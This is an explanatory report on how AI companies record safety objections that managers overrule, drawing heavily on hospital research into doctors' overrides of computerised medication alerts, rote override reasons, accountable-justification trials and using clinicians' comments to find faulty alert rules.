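# Records of overridden safety objections at AI companies: what they reveal, what they hide, and how to design them

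## What is an overridden safety objection, and what does a record of one contain?

AI companies employ people to look for dangers in the models they build, and those people sometimes conclude that the company should not yet train, use or release a model. A *safety objection* is a claim, stated by a person or group, that a planned action is too risky or that the evidence for its safety is inadequate. An *override* is a decision by someone with authority to go ahead despite a warning or an objection. The *override record* is the documentation of the objection, the decision, the reasons given and any later follow-up.

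In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI company notices on Monday that the safety tests for a new model consisted of single questions and answers, although customers will let the model work for hours at a time with access to their files. On Tuesday she writes to the release manager that the tests are inadequate. He reads her message, expects monitoring after launch to catch whatever the tests missed, and releases the model on Thursday as scheduled. In the release log he writes, "All required evaluations complete. Approved." The entry is true because nobody had required longer tests.

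### From concern to follow-up

A later reader can learn from the evaluator's concern only after five steps: the concern arises, she voices it, someone writes it down, someone makes a decision, and someone eventually compares the decision with what happened. The record can be missing or wrong at every step.

A concern arises only if someone is looking for problems. If the company had employed no evaluator who knew how customers would use the model, the file would contain no objection, just as it would if the model had nothing wrong with it. The record can also make a concern look more recent than it was. Anyone who reconstructs the case from the Tuesday message will conclude that the company had two days' notice, but it had months if the evaluator's team had known since spring that its tests were too short.

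Then she has to speak. With two days to go, she might keep quiet, or turn "these tests are inadequate" into "longer tests would be good for the next version". A *chilling effect* occurs when people stay silent or soften what they say because they fear the consequences. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-run AI programme, notes that fear of retaliation has often deterred staff at US agencies from using official dissent channels, although most of those agencies formally prohibit retaliation. Other concerns have not yet become objections. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lets employees make informal inquiries about possible breaches of its safety policy. An inquiry may lead to reassurance, a formal report or nothing, and a count of formal reports misses the first and last of these outcomes.

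In the invented case, the objection appears in a message but not in the release log, so an auditor who reads only the log won't find it. A corridor conversation would have left no record. What a record says also depends on who writes it. The release manager might summarise the exchange as "evaluator suggested further testing", which omits the evaluator's claim that the evidence was inadequate. At NASA, the US space agency, dissenters must specifically ask for their dissent to be recorded (NASA, 2023). *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a NASA presentation on the procedure, distinguishes this documented Formal Dissent from informal, well-reasoned disagreement, which it calls important in a healthy organisation.

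Gaps at this step also make any count unreliable. To interpret a count of overrides, a reader needs the *denominator*, which is the total number of cases (concerns, objections or decisions). Three recorded overrides in a year are most of the objections if staff raised four, but less than 1% if they raised four hundred. A company that records only the objections it overrides cannot calculate that share.

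The decision itself can be hard to find, because "Approved" does not show who approved the release or whether that person had seen the objection. If the release manager had never opened the message, the model would still have shipped despite the objection, but nobody would have made a decision about it. Calling that an override would confuse neglect with judgement. Hospital researchers who study how doctors respond to computer warnings define overrides more loosely. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) allows nonresponse and limited response to count as overrides, along with outright dismissal.

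Flaws in the recorded reason are harder to notice. A *rote reason* is one that somebody enters only to get past a prompt, such as "benefits outweigh risks" picked from a menu. It tells a later reader nothing about the decision. The release manager's real reason, that monitoring would catch what the tests missed, was specific and may have been good, but nobody can test it because he never wrote it down. If he had written "monitoring will catch failures in long sessions within a day", a reader six months later could check whether the monitoring or the customers noticed first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains a roughly similar commitment. When the company accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, it documents its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding.

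The last step fails most simply when nobody checks what happened after the decision. Even when somebody does, the outcome can mislead. If the failure that worried the evaluator would happen only once in several years, six months without an incident is little evidence that the decision was right. Nor does an accident do much to show that the decision was wrong if nobody had raised its cause.

### What counts as an override

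With small changes, the case would no longer be a full override. If the release manager has another team run the longer tests on Wednesday, and the model passes, he has answered the objection. If he ships on Thursday but withholds access to customers' files, he has accepted part of it and overridden the rest, since the model will still work for hours at a stretch, which nobody has tested. If the evaluator learns that colleagues had already run long sessions and tells him she is satisfied, she has withdrawn the objection. A form with a single "resolved" box would record all three outcomes and the original override the same way.

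Withdrawal probably needs the most care. Unless somebody recorded the reason, the file of an evaluator who dropped her objection after a third unfriendly meeting looks the same as the file of a colleague who was persuaded by the evidence.

Under NASA's rules, a team member facing a decision may agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. The second option fits none of these endings and quite possibly leaves no record. By the definitions used here, it is still an override if the person told the decision-maker beforehand that the action was too risky, but not if they kept the doubt private.

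An override can be the right decision. The evaluator may have misjudged how customers would use the model, or the monitoring may have been good enough. If every objection stopped a release, a company's most cautious employee could veto any release. An *appropriate override* is one that independent reviewers, using set criteria, judge to have been right on the facts of the case. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a hospital study by Nanji and colleagues, which found that nearly all overrides of warnings about duplicate drugs and drug allergies were appropriate, while most overrides of warnings about a patient's kidneys or age were not.

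That kind of verdict requires criteria. In the hospital studies that Ray and colleagues traced, clinicians judged appropriateness against earlier research and guidelines, or by methods the studies did not report. To judge the Thursday release in the same way, a reviewer would first have to find an agreed standard for how long a safety test should run.

### Who objects and who decides

The objector at an AI company is usually someone close to the evidence, such as an evaluator who ran the tests or a researcher who works on safeguards. Outsiders can also object. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four outside groups would assess models and safeguards from within the company, under protocols that include dispute resolution. A safety committee often weighs the evaluators' results and makes a recommendation. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG)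 does this, and the company's leadership makes the decision. Executives tend to have final authority, though arrangements vary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' published policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that Cohere's chief executive delegates final authority to the chief scientist, while at Naver the board or its risk committee decides. Boards more often oversee than decide, but some decisions require their approval. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and a separate trust must approve the risk report when the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to existing risk.

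An objection can therefore be overridden at several levels. A manager can overrule an evaluator, a committee can recommend release despite its own staff's doubts, and a chief executive can overrule the committee. Outsiders tend to notice the last of these. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the SAG and that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority.

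The timing of objections varies too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards, so the same worry might come up three times before different people. The people involved also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains. If outsiders can dispute whether a team exists, a record that gives only a team's name may not identify anyone a few years later.

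### What the record is for

People want override records for three purposes. One is accountability, which means establishing later who knew what, who decided, and on what grounds. This requires names, dates, the objector's own words, and a reader with some authority to ask questions. Such a reader is often missing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, argues that the companies' voluntary commitments don't require them to justify safety decisions to any outside body.

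Another purpose of these records is to give early warning that a process is failing. If five evaluators in two months object that they had too little time to test, the schedule is the problem, whatever the merits of each release. This works only if someone reads the objections together soon after they are filed, and if people are willing to file concerns they cannot yet prove.

The remaining purpose is to learn which warnings are poor. An automated test that flags every model for the same harmless quirk wastes attention, and the people who dismiss its warnings know this best. Hospitals already use overrides in this way. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, set out to collect doctors' reasons for overriding alerts, partly so that hospitals could soften some warnings and switch off those with little clinical value.

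A record design that serves one purpose well can damage another. Suppose a manager who overrides a failing test must sign a written reason. The test's maintainers need to know that "this test has failed every model since March and has never been right". But a manager who expects a lawyer or a journalist to read the entry will be tempted to write that the residual risk is acceptable given existing mitigations, which is safer to sign but useless to the maintainers.

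Thresholds cause a similar conflict. NASA asks that a Formal Dissent have a clear and sound rationale, and excludes vague opposition. That suits a procedure in which a senior official must rule on the dispute and explain the ruling. The same requirement would work poorly for early warning, because it would exclude half-formed worries that might have confirmed one another.

The purposes of a record also differ in which names they require. Accountability for the decision requires the decider's name but not obviously the objector's, and objectors who fear retaliation will want to withhold theirs. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no guarantee of anonymity or of protection from retaliation in the OpenAI framework it examined. As for publication, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that pressure to disclose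 internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, because they might then have to disclose what they found. The paper does not measure this effect, but the argument about incentives is plausible and applies with some force to a file of overruled objections.

### Hospital alerts and alert fatigue

Hospitals have by far the most data on recorded overrides because computers there both issue the warnings and keep the records. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's information and shows an *alert* if it finds a conflict, such as with another drug or a known allergy. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or proceed despite the alert, and many systems prompt for a reason before accepting the order.

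Public money spread this arrangement quickly in the United States. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes tens of billions of federal stimulus dollars behind the adoption of electronic health records, which came with alerts. Because the software logs alerts and responses, researchers can count them years later. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) used system-generated reports covering two and a half years in Saudi Arabia, including the reasons clinicians entered for their overrides. The study by Nanji and colleagues covered nearly 340,000 overrides over three years at a single institution, far more than an AI company that releases ten models a year will ever have.

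The comparison is limited because software raises the alerts, so nobody has to spend effort or risk a career to give a warning. Hospital logs therefore show what people write when they override a warning, but provide very little evidence of whether a person would have dared to give one. The doctor also both receives the warning and decides what to do, with no colleague waiting for an answer.

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to dismiss warnings unread when there are too many of them or most are irrelevant. AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) cites one hospital where the monitors on 66 intensive-care beds produced more than two million alerts in a month, and a study in which primary care clinicians received over a hundred a day. Most alerts have no clinical consequence, so clinicians are usually right to ignore them, but the habit causes harm when they also ignore the few that matter. AHRQ describes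 a teenager in hospital who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the doctor who ordered it to "just ignore the alerts". Alerts still do some good. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review, found moderately strong evidence that computerised ordering with medication alerts is associated with fewer medication errors.

A high override rate does not establish alert fatigue, though people often assume it does. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* reports that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts and that the overrides are often justified. Ray and colleagues reviewed 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined fatigue by criteria a researcher could use to identify it. They suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. Fatigued clinicians would dismiss every type at about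 the same rate. If the rates differ, clinicians are still discriminating between alerts, perhaps badly, and the remedy may be a clearer warning about the serious interactions rather than fewer warnings overall. They recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which requires someone to have judged which responses were appropriate before fatigue set in.

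AHRQ reports that the developers of these systems have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed without a warning. Here accountability interferes with learning, since removing the useless alerts seems the obvious cure. Keeping an alert that almost everyone dismisses protects the vendor but gives doctors another box to click through.

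## When do recorded override reasons tell hospitals little?

Hospital logs often don't explain why doctors overrode alerts, even when they include the doctors' reasons. At two teaching hospitals in Riyadh, software generated 4,446,730 medication alerts between June 2015 and December 2017, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Alsaidan and colleagues counted the reasons and found that 43% of the entries were "physician approved override". Another 38% were "no overridden reason selected", which was an option on the menu.

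None of the options doctors could select gave a reason for going ahead, such as a test result or the lack of an alternative drug. One option was "Physician approved override", and the others recorded only that somebody had reviewed, addressed or judged the matter. Doctors could also type their own reason, but they did so for less than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless characters such as "CCCC". A few of the remaining entries were useful. In one, the doctor explained that the patient was struggling with refills that fell due at different times, and so had received all the prescriptions that day.

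The doctors may not have read the options closely either. They chose "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times, although they overrode only 310,096 alerts about drug interactions. The hospitals' figures contain one reason per override, so the doctors must have chosen it at least 19,510 times for alerts about something else.

Despite these poor reasons, two clinical pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the overrides judged 79.5% of them appropriate. The exact share is uncertain, because a pilot with 92 alerts had given 59%, and the main sample took similar numbers from most types of alert, however common each type was. The pharmacists could judge the overrides only by reading the patients' health records. The reason field would rarely have helped them tell the 244 appropriate overrides from the other 63. An AI company whose release log contains only sign-offs can't review its overrides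 this way unless it also keeps the test results and messages from the time.

### Menus that don't fit the alert

A doctor can select the true reason for an override only if the menu lists it. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers drug-interaction alerts at ten American sites in 2016. Doctors overrode 91% of about 3.1 million alerts and chose a reason from the menu for 71% of the overrides. The sites offered 177 different reasons in total, on menus of three to 100 options.

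Half of those reasons (89 of the 177) had nothing to do with drug interactions. Seven of the ten sites offered at least one of these unrelated reasons, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant" or "Barrett's esophagus", a condition of the gullet. Many sites used a single list for every kind of medication alert, in some cases because their software did not allow separate lists.

Doctors picked an irrelevant reason 84,911 times, about 4% of all the reasons they recorded. This is best read as a minimum for careless entries, since a doctor clicking at random may hit "benefit outweighs risk", which looks like a considered answer. Wright and colleagues suspect that long lists lead people to pick at random or, where a reason is optional, to skip the question. Their figures fit the claim about skipping only loosely. Doctors gave a reason for 12% of overrides at the site with 100 options, but for 82% and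 8% at the two sites with three options.

The menus also limit comparison between hospitals, because differences in the recorded reasons partly reflect differences in the options doctors were given. The most common category, "will monitor or take precautions", accounted for about 40% of recorded reasons although only five sites offered it. AHRQ (2024) has since published a taxonomy of override reasons, which also draws on articles about why patients decline medical advice.

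Override reasons can tell a hospital little when the menu omits the most likely explanation. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* analysed 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, where doctors overrode 98.9% of them. The most frequent reason, at 43%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", although the alerts concerned allergies. In 52% of the alerts, the patient had already received the same drug after the allergy was recorded, so the doctor had some grounds to think the patient tolerated it. None of the nine reasons in the study's table mentions tolerance, and only 0.4% of entries were "Allergy information not correct". A hospital that wanted to correct its allergy lists would learn more from its records of which drugs patients had received than from its doctors' stated reasons.

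### Override rates and harm

Finding out whether overrides were right requires looking at the patients. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gathers studies that did this, including the inpatient study of nearly 340,000 overrides, in which about 60% were judged appropriate. In an outpatient study, doctors overrode 53% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers checked 600 of those overrides and found 53% appropriate on average, ranging from 12% for kidney function alerts to 92% for allergy alerts.

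Those verdicts depend heavily on who sets the criteria and which cases they examine. The same outpatient study judged 12% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate, while *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), which also studied outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011, judged 68% appropriate. Doctors probably did not differ that much between the studies. Slight's team sampled only the doctors who overrode most often, but that should if anything have lowered their figure, so different criteria are the likelier explanation.

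Comparing types of alert within a single study is safer, and it shows how an override rate can mislead. In six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, doctors overrode 97% of alerts about kidney function but only 2% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Reviewers found 87.5% of the kidney overrides they examined appropriate, partly because about half of those alerts concerned orders of potassium or magnesium and had little clinical significance. They found only three of the 21 age-related overrides they examined appropriate, so anyone who looked only at the rates would have investigated the wrong type of alert. The age alerts were probably so relevant that doctors accepted them unless they had a strong view, and most of the few overrides were mistakes.

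Riyadh had a milder version of the same pattern. Doctors there overrode 49% of alerts about newly recorded allergies, well below the average for all alerts, but the pharmacists judged only 16 of the 37 such overrides in their sample appropriate. A falling override rate could therefore mean that doctors have become more careful, or that the hospital has removed useless alerts while dangerous overrides continue at the same pace.

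The intensive-care reviewers also looked for injuries after 2,448 overrides, 81.6% of which they judged appropriate. Possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones, a roughly sixfold difference that remained after adjustment for how ill the patients were. The finding rests on 56 injuries, 52 of them only possibly due to the drug, and the study could not establish that inappropriate overrides caused them. The link between the reviewers' verdicts and patient injuries is still the best reason to take independent review seriously. The doctors' own entries would have been a poor guide to the risky overrides, because "will monitor" was the most common reason for interaction, dose and kidney alerts alike.

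People can at least check a more specific reason. In another intensive-care study in the same review, some doctors had overridden alerts with the reason "inaccurate warning". Reviewers agreed with the doctors on 40 of 48 allergy alerts and on none of 15 drug-interaction alerts. The hospital could learn from this that its allergy alerts needed correcting and that its doctors were misjudging some interactions, which it could not have learned from "physician approved override".

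### Intentions that nobody checked

"Will monitor" looks like a better reason than "approved" because it commits the doctor to doing something. Slight and colleagues checked whether doctors followed through. They reviewed patients' charts for eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates in 36 primary care practices. Doctors had selected "will monitor as recommended" in 121 appropriate overrides but ordered the test in time in only 43 (35.5%). The deadlines were not strict. For example, doctors had three weeks to order the clotting test for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

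In 80 other cases, the doctor had selected "other" and left the explanation blank. The researchers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them, most often that the patient had previously had both drugs together. This result is not strictly comparable with the one for monitoring, because a possible reason is easier to find than a completed test. But an auditor who checked only whether doctors had completed the field would have failed these 70 entries while passing the 78 in which doctors promised monitoring that never took place.

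Software rarely helps doctors keep these promises. At the sites Wright and colleagues studied, choosing "will monitor" recorded the intention but almost never ordered a test, so the doctor had to remember to order it separately. Doctors could also choose "defer to pharmacist", but the system didn't necessarily refer the matter to one, so a later reader might think someone had taken responsibility when nobody had.

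Some doctors at those sites overrode warnings they agreed with. They chose reasons such as "Order this agent, will stop other drug", which means that they intended to act on the warning. Some of the systems did not let doctors stop an existing prescription from within the alert. To switch to the new drug, a doctor had to override the alert, which the log counted as a dismissed warning, and then cancel the old drug.

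A randomised trial shows how much a log can miss in this way. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics. The alert recommended a drug, with the order already ticked. To close it, the doctor had to accept it, defer it, or override it with a reason. The designers meant this to work as an *accountable justification*, a requirement to write a reason that others will see under the writer's name. Choosing a reason from a menu, as the doctors did, is a weak form of that.

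Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts. Their most common reasons were "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" (22.7% of all alerts), "will review chart" (15.1%) and "will discuss with patient" (14.4%). These are sensible steps before changing somebody's medication, but nobody verified that the doctors took them. Doctors deferred a further 14.6% of alerts by choosing "remind me next visit", which needed no justification. In 18 of those 182 cases, the doctor deferred again at a later visit. Samal and colleagues think the doctors may have valued the information but run out of time, or may have deferred to avoid giving a reason, and the log is compatible with either explanation.

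The alert worked, although these figures make it look like a failure. Doctors who saw it placed and signed orders in line with its recommendation more often than doctors in the control group (49.9% versus 34.6%), and their patients' blood pressure improved significantly more. Many doctors seem to have dismissed the alert, thought about it, and then prescribed the drug in their usual way. A warning can therefore work even when the record shows that the doctor overrode it. The researchers could see the effect only because they had a control group, in which the software identified patients by the same rules but showed the doctor nothing.

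Counting every accepted alert as a success can overstate how well alerts work. In four cases, a doctor appears to have ordered a drug through the alert by mistake. One patient noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on their medication list and wrote to say they had never taken it.

Something similar could happen to a safety objection at an AI company. A release manager might overrule an evaluator but add monitoring the following week because of her objection. If the record ends at "overruled", the company will underestimate what its evaluators contribute, and the evaluators may too.

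### Why reasons become rote

The obvious cause of uninformative override reasons is the number of alerts. Inpatient doctors in Riyadh received more than three alerts for every drug they ordered, and a doctor who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several "duplicate drug" warnings. Physicians in Birmingham told researchers informally that they often know when a false alarm is coming and select a meaningless reason, such as the default option. If a doctor chooses a reason before reading the warning, it can't explain their response to it. Comment boxes also collect meaningless entries. *Why do users override alerts?* analysed comments from a year of alerts at Vanderbilt University's medical centre, but first had to exclude single characters, "na", "ok" and what appeared to be passwords.

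AI companies handle far fewer cases than hospitals, so irrelevant warnings could become a problem for them sooner than the number of warnings. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 28 of 382 reviewed alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share across all alerts was probably higher. In Birmingham, 90% of allergy alerts were for a drug other than the one to which the patient had a recorded allergy. When a warning is wrong for the same reason every time, doctors have nothing new to write about the patient, and if a form requires a fresh justification, they will invent or copy one.

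Bad timing can also subtly affect the reasons doctors record. The blood pressure alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart, because the designers found no other moment that was common to all the doctors' routines and still allowed them to prescribe. One doctor replied, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". A doctor who hasn't yet examined the patient can honestly enter only an intention, so the many promises in that log may reflect the alert's timing more than the doctors' diligence. Logs may not show such circumstances. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards, during and outside ward rounds, and then interviewed them. The prescribers overrode 69% of the 199 alerts observed.

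Override reasons can be uninformative even when someone reads them. At six medical centres for American veterans, the software sent each override reason to a pharmacist, who had to approve the order before anyone dispensed the drug. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined 291,890 overrides from these centres. Prescribers had to type a reason for interactions that the centres classed as critical, yet they left 53% of the fields blank, possibly because the software accepted a single space as an answer. The researchers counted a reason as useful to the pharmacist if it showed awareness of the danger and described some step to reduce it. Only 20% of all critical overrides had a useful reason, and only 43% of those where the prescriber filled in the field.

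The study suggests that prescribers may have seen the alert as an aid to their own decision rather than a way to tell the pharmacist anything. Many wrote that the patient had been taking the combination, presumably as reassurance, but did not say whether the patient had come to any harm. A pharmacist who wanted to be sure would have had to contact the prescriber. The researchers suspect that pharmacists often let such orders through for fear of raising too many false alarms.

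## When has recording a reason improved decisions or warnings?

Recording a reason can improve both the decision at hand and later warnings. A doctor who has to explain overriding an alert may reconsider the order, and the people who maintain the alert may read the reason and fix a fault. Researchers have tested the first effect in randomised trials. The evidence for the second comes mostly from hospitals that examined their own alerts without a control group.

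### Reasons that colleagues can read

The best evidence that writing a reason can change a decision comes from a trial that Meeker and colleagues published in 2016. It aimed to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for influenza, acute bronchitis and ordinary colds, which antibiotics don't help. The trial, described in Healio's medical news report *Durable change in antibiotic prescribing requires long-term interventions* (2017), randomised 47 primary care practices with 248 clinicians and ran for 18 months. It tested accountable justification alongside two other interventions. "Peer comparison" was a monthly email that compared a clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the lowest rates among colleagues. "Suggested alternatives" offered non-antibiotic treatments when a clinician tried to order an antibiotic. Control practices received only education about the guidelines.

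*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a systematic review, describes how an earlier pilot used the justification prompt. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, an alert summarised the guideline for that diagnosis and asked for a justification in free text. It warned that the text would go into the patient's medical record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician wrote nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given", which made the omission visible. A clinician who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything, and the software added nothing to the record. It also didn't show the alert for patients whose chronic conditions exempted them from the guideline.

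Another review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, reports that the larger trial used the same methods. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with accountable justification than in the control group (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), or roughly one unnecessary prescription avoided for every 14 visits. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) gives a figure of one for every eight patients, but this covers both justification and peer comparison, the two interventions that worked, and presumably adds their effects together.

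The pilot, reported by Persell and colleagues (2016) in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tested the same three interventions over about 3,100 visits and found that none had a significant effect on prescribing for the target diagnoses. That prescribing still fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, possibly because all the clinicians had completed an educational module or because they knew they were in a study. The pilot was also too small to settle much. The review gives an odds ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29, so the true effect could have been to halve or double the odds of a prescription. The two trials are therefore compatible, and the larger one deserves more weight. But a hospital that had introduced the prompt without a control group would have seen prescribing fall by almost four-fifths and credited the prompt with the whole drop.

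The larger trial can't show which part of the prompt reduced prescribing. Clinicians saw the guideline, had to type something, and knew that colleagues might read it. Any of these might have been enough on its own. The suggested alternatives also interrupted the order but did not significantly reduce prescribing. This is only weak evidence that interruption alone doesn't explain the result, because the two groups ended the trial with similar prescribing rates (7.4% and 6.1%).

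The setting also favoured success. For these diagnoses, less prescribing is almost always better, so researchers could count improvement without judging each case.

### After the prompt disappeared

Linder and colleagues (2017) checked prescribing in the same practices 12 months after the interventions ended. Healio reports the rates below. The last two columns show how far each group's rate was below the control group's.

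| Group | Rate at end of intervention | Rate 12 months later | Gap at end (points) | Gap 12 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (education only) | 14.2% | 11.8% | – | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 | 5.5 |

Most of the benefit of accountable justification disappeared within a year. Prescribing in that group rose by 4.1 points, more than in any other, while the control group continued to improve. These are simple differences, not the trial's adjusted estimates, but Northwestern University describes the same pattern. The effect of peer comparison lasted longer and was still statistically significant relative to the control group after a year. The researchers suggest that the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians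 saw themselves, while the justifications depended on a software prompt.

Even peer comparison loses some of its effect once the feedback stops. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 29 practices that had received an educational session and feedback on how they compared with their peers. Antibiotic prescribing fell from 35.2% of visits to 23.0%, then rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, reversing about half of the improvement.

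Jason Doctor, a researcher on the justification trial, recommended leaving such prompts in place because they cost little. That is sensible, but the trial showed only that the prompt still worked after 18 months. Clinicians who have seen it for five years may well answer with a stock sentence.

### When the software barely allows an override

Making an override nearly impossible, instead of only requiring a reason for it, can delay urgent treatment. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert against prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause dangerous bleeding. The alert was almost a *hard stop*, leaving the prescriber very little room to proceed. The trial ended early because the alert had delayed treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, reports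 clinically important delays for four patients who needed treatment immediately.

Four patients is a small number, but an override would have been appropriate for all of them. A rule that is right for most patients harms the exceptions if clinicians can't override it quickly. The justification prompt avoided this problem because a clinician who was sure that a patient needed the antibiotic could type a one-sentence reason and continue.

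The hard stop also shows why hospitals need to track what happens to patients as well as what doctors order. In a log that recorded only whether doctors had dropped the risky combination, the four delays would have looked like successes. The same review mentions an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, after which surgical infections increased. These cases are exceptions, since almost all the studies in the review found that alerts improved prescribing, and most of those that reported on patients' health found a benefit. But the main outcome in the antibiotic trial was also prescribing, which is a substitute for patients' health, though a good one in this case.

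### Angry comments as fault reports

Recording reasons can also improve warnings, but only if somebody reads the reasons. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, this began by chance when a student researcher reviewing overrides noticed that some comments expressed strong frustration with the alerts. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then checked whether the doctors' complaints were justified.

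Comments on alerts often pointed to problems with the rules behind them. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 alert rules fired at least once, and 120 of them drew ten or more comments. A reviewer compared up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. She found 62 rules that were broken and 13 that worked as designed but didn't account for something important in the chart, together 27% of the 282 rules. A single alert that contradicted a rule's stated logic was enough to class the rule as broken, so the figure doesn't show how often the faulty rules misfired. Nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer comments, and some of those were probably broken too.

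The comments sometimes also identified the fault. One rule warned that patients on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Doctors complained that there was a recent test, and one wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", which is a normal level. The rule misfired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (the blood cells in the sample had burst) instead of a number. After the hospital corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a common type of heart drug, for patients already taking one called carvedilol. Comments on that rule included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". The software had filed carvedilol under a different class.

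Acting on a justified complaint doesn't always help much. Doctors objected to reminders about cyclosporine blood tests for patients who only used the drug as eye drops. They were right, and the hospital changed the rule, but the number of alerts didn't fall significantly.

Because few hospitals can investigate every rule, the researchers also tested ways to choose which to examine first. When they ranked the rules by how often doctors commented, only eight of the top 20 had a fault, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Ranking them using a list of words, phrases and punctuation that signalled annoyance found 16 faulty rules in the top 20, and a simple machine-learning classifier found 17. The tone of the comments was therefore a better guide than their frequency, and a form that required measured, professional language might have removed that signal.

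The hospital group decided that the classifier wasn't worth the trouble because the comments averaged 25 characters and staff could read all of them. The team that maintains the alerts now receives a daily email with every comment from the previous 24 hours, and the irritated ones are highlighted. The team also looks for sudden changes in how often each rule fires, but comments can reveal rules that this check misses because they have been wrong since they were installed.

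### Reason lists that point to a fault

A menu can also collect fault reports if it includes an option for reporting that the warning is wrong. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) describes how clinicians used such an option, "inaccurate warning", in the intensive-care study in which reviewers agreed with doctors about most allergy alerts and no drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides (1.0%), and 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode an alert ever used it. They seem to have chosen it deliberately rather than clicking the same option every time, since even the doctor who used it most did so for only 39% of his or her overrides.

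When clinicians called a dose alert inaccurate, reviewers agreed in 21 of 30 cases. The faults behind these alerts were specific enough to repair. For example, some alerts did not account for dialysis, which changes the right dose. In 30 of the 40 cases where reviewers agreed that an allergy alert was inaccurate, the patient had already tolerated the drug. Other allergy alerts came from errors in the allergy list. One patient's severe reaction to seafood was recorded as an iodine allergy, which set off a warning about amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine.

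The drug interaction result probably makes the doctors look worse than they were. Reviewers judged an override inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk, however rare the harm, and the researchers acknowledge that very few interaction alerts could count as inaccurate by that standard. Most of the alerts concerned heart rhythm disturbances. A doctor in an intensive care unit, where staff watch patients closely, may have chosen "inaccurate" to mean that the risk was under control. That was the wrong word, but doctors who chose a listed reason from the menu could not add a comment.

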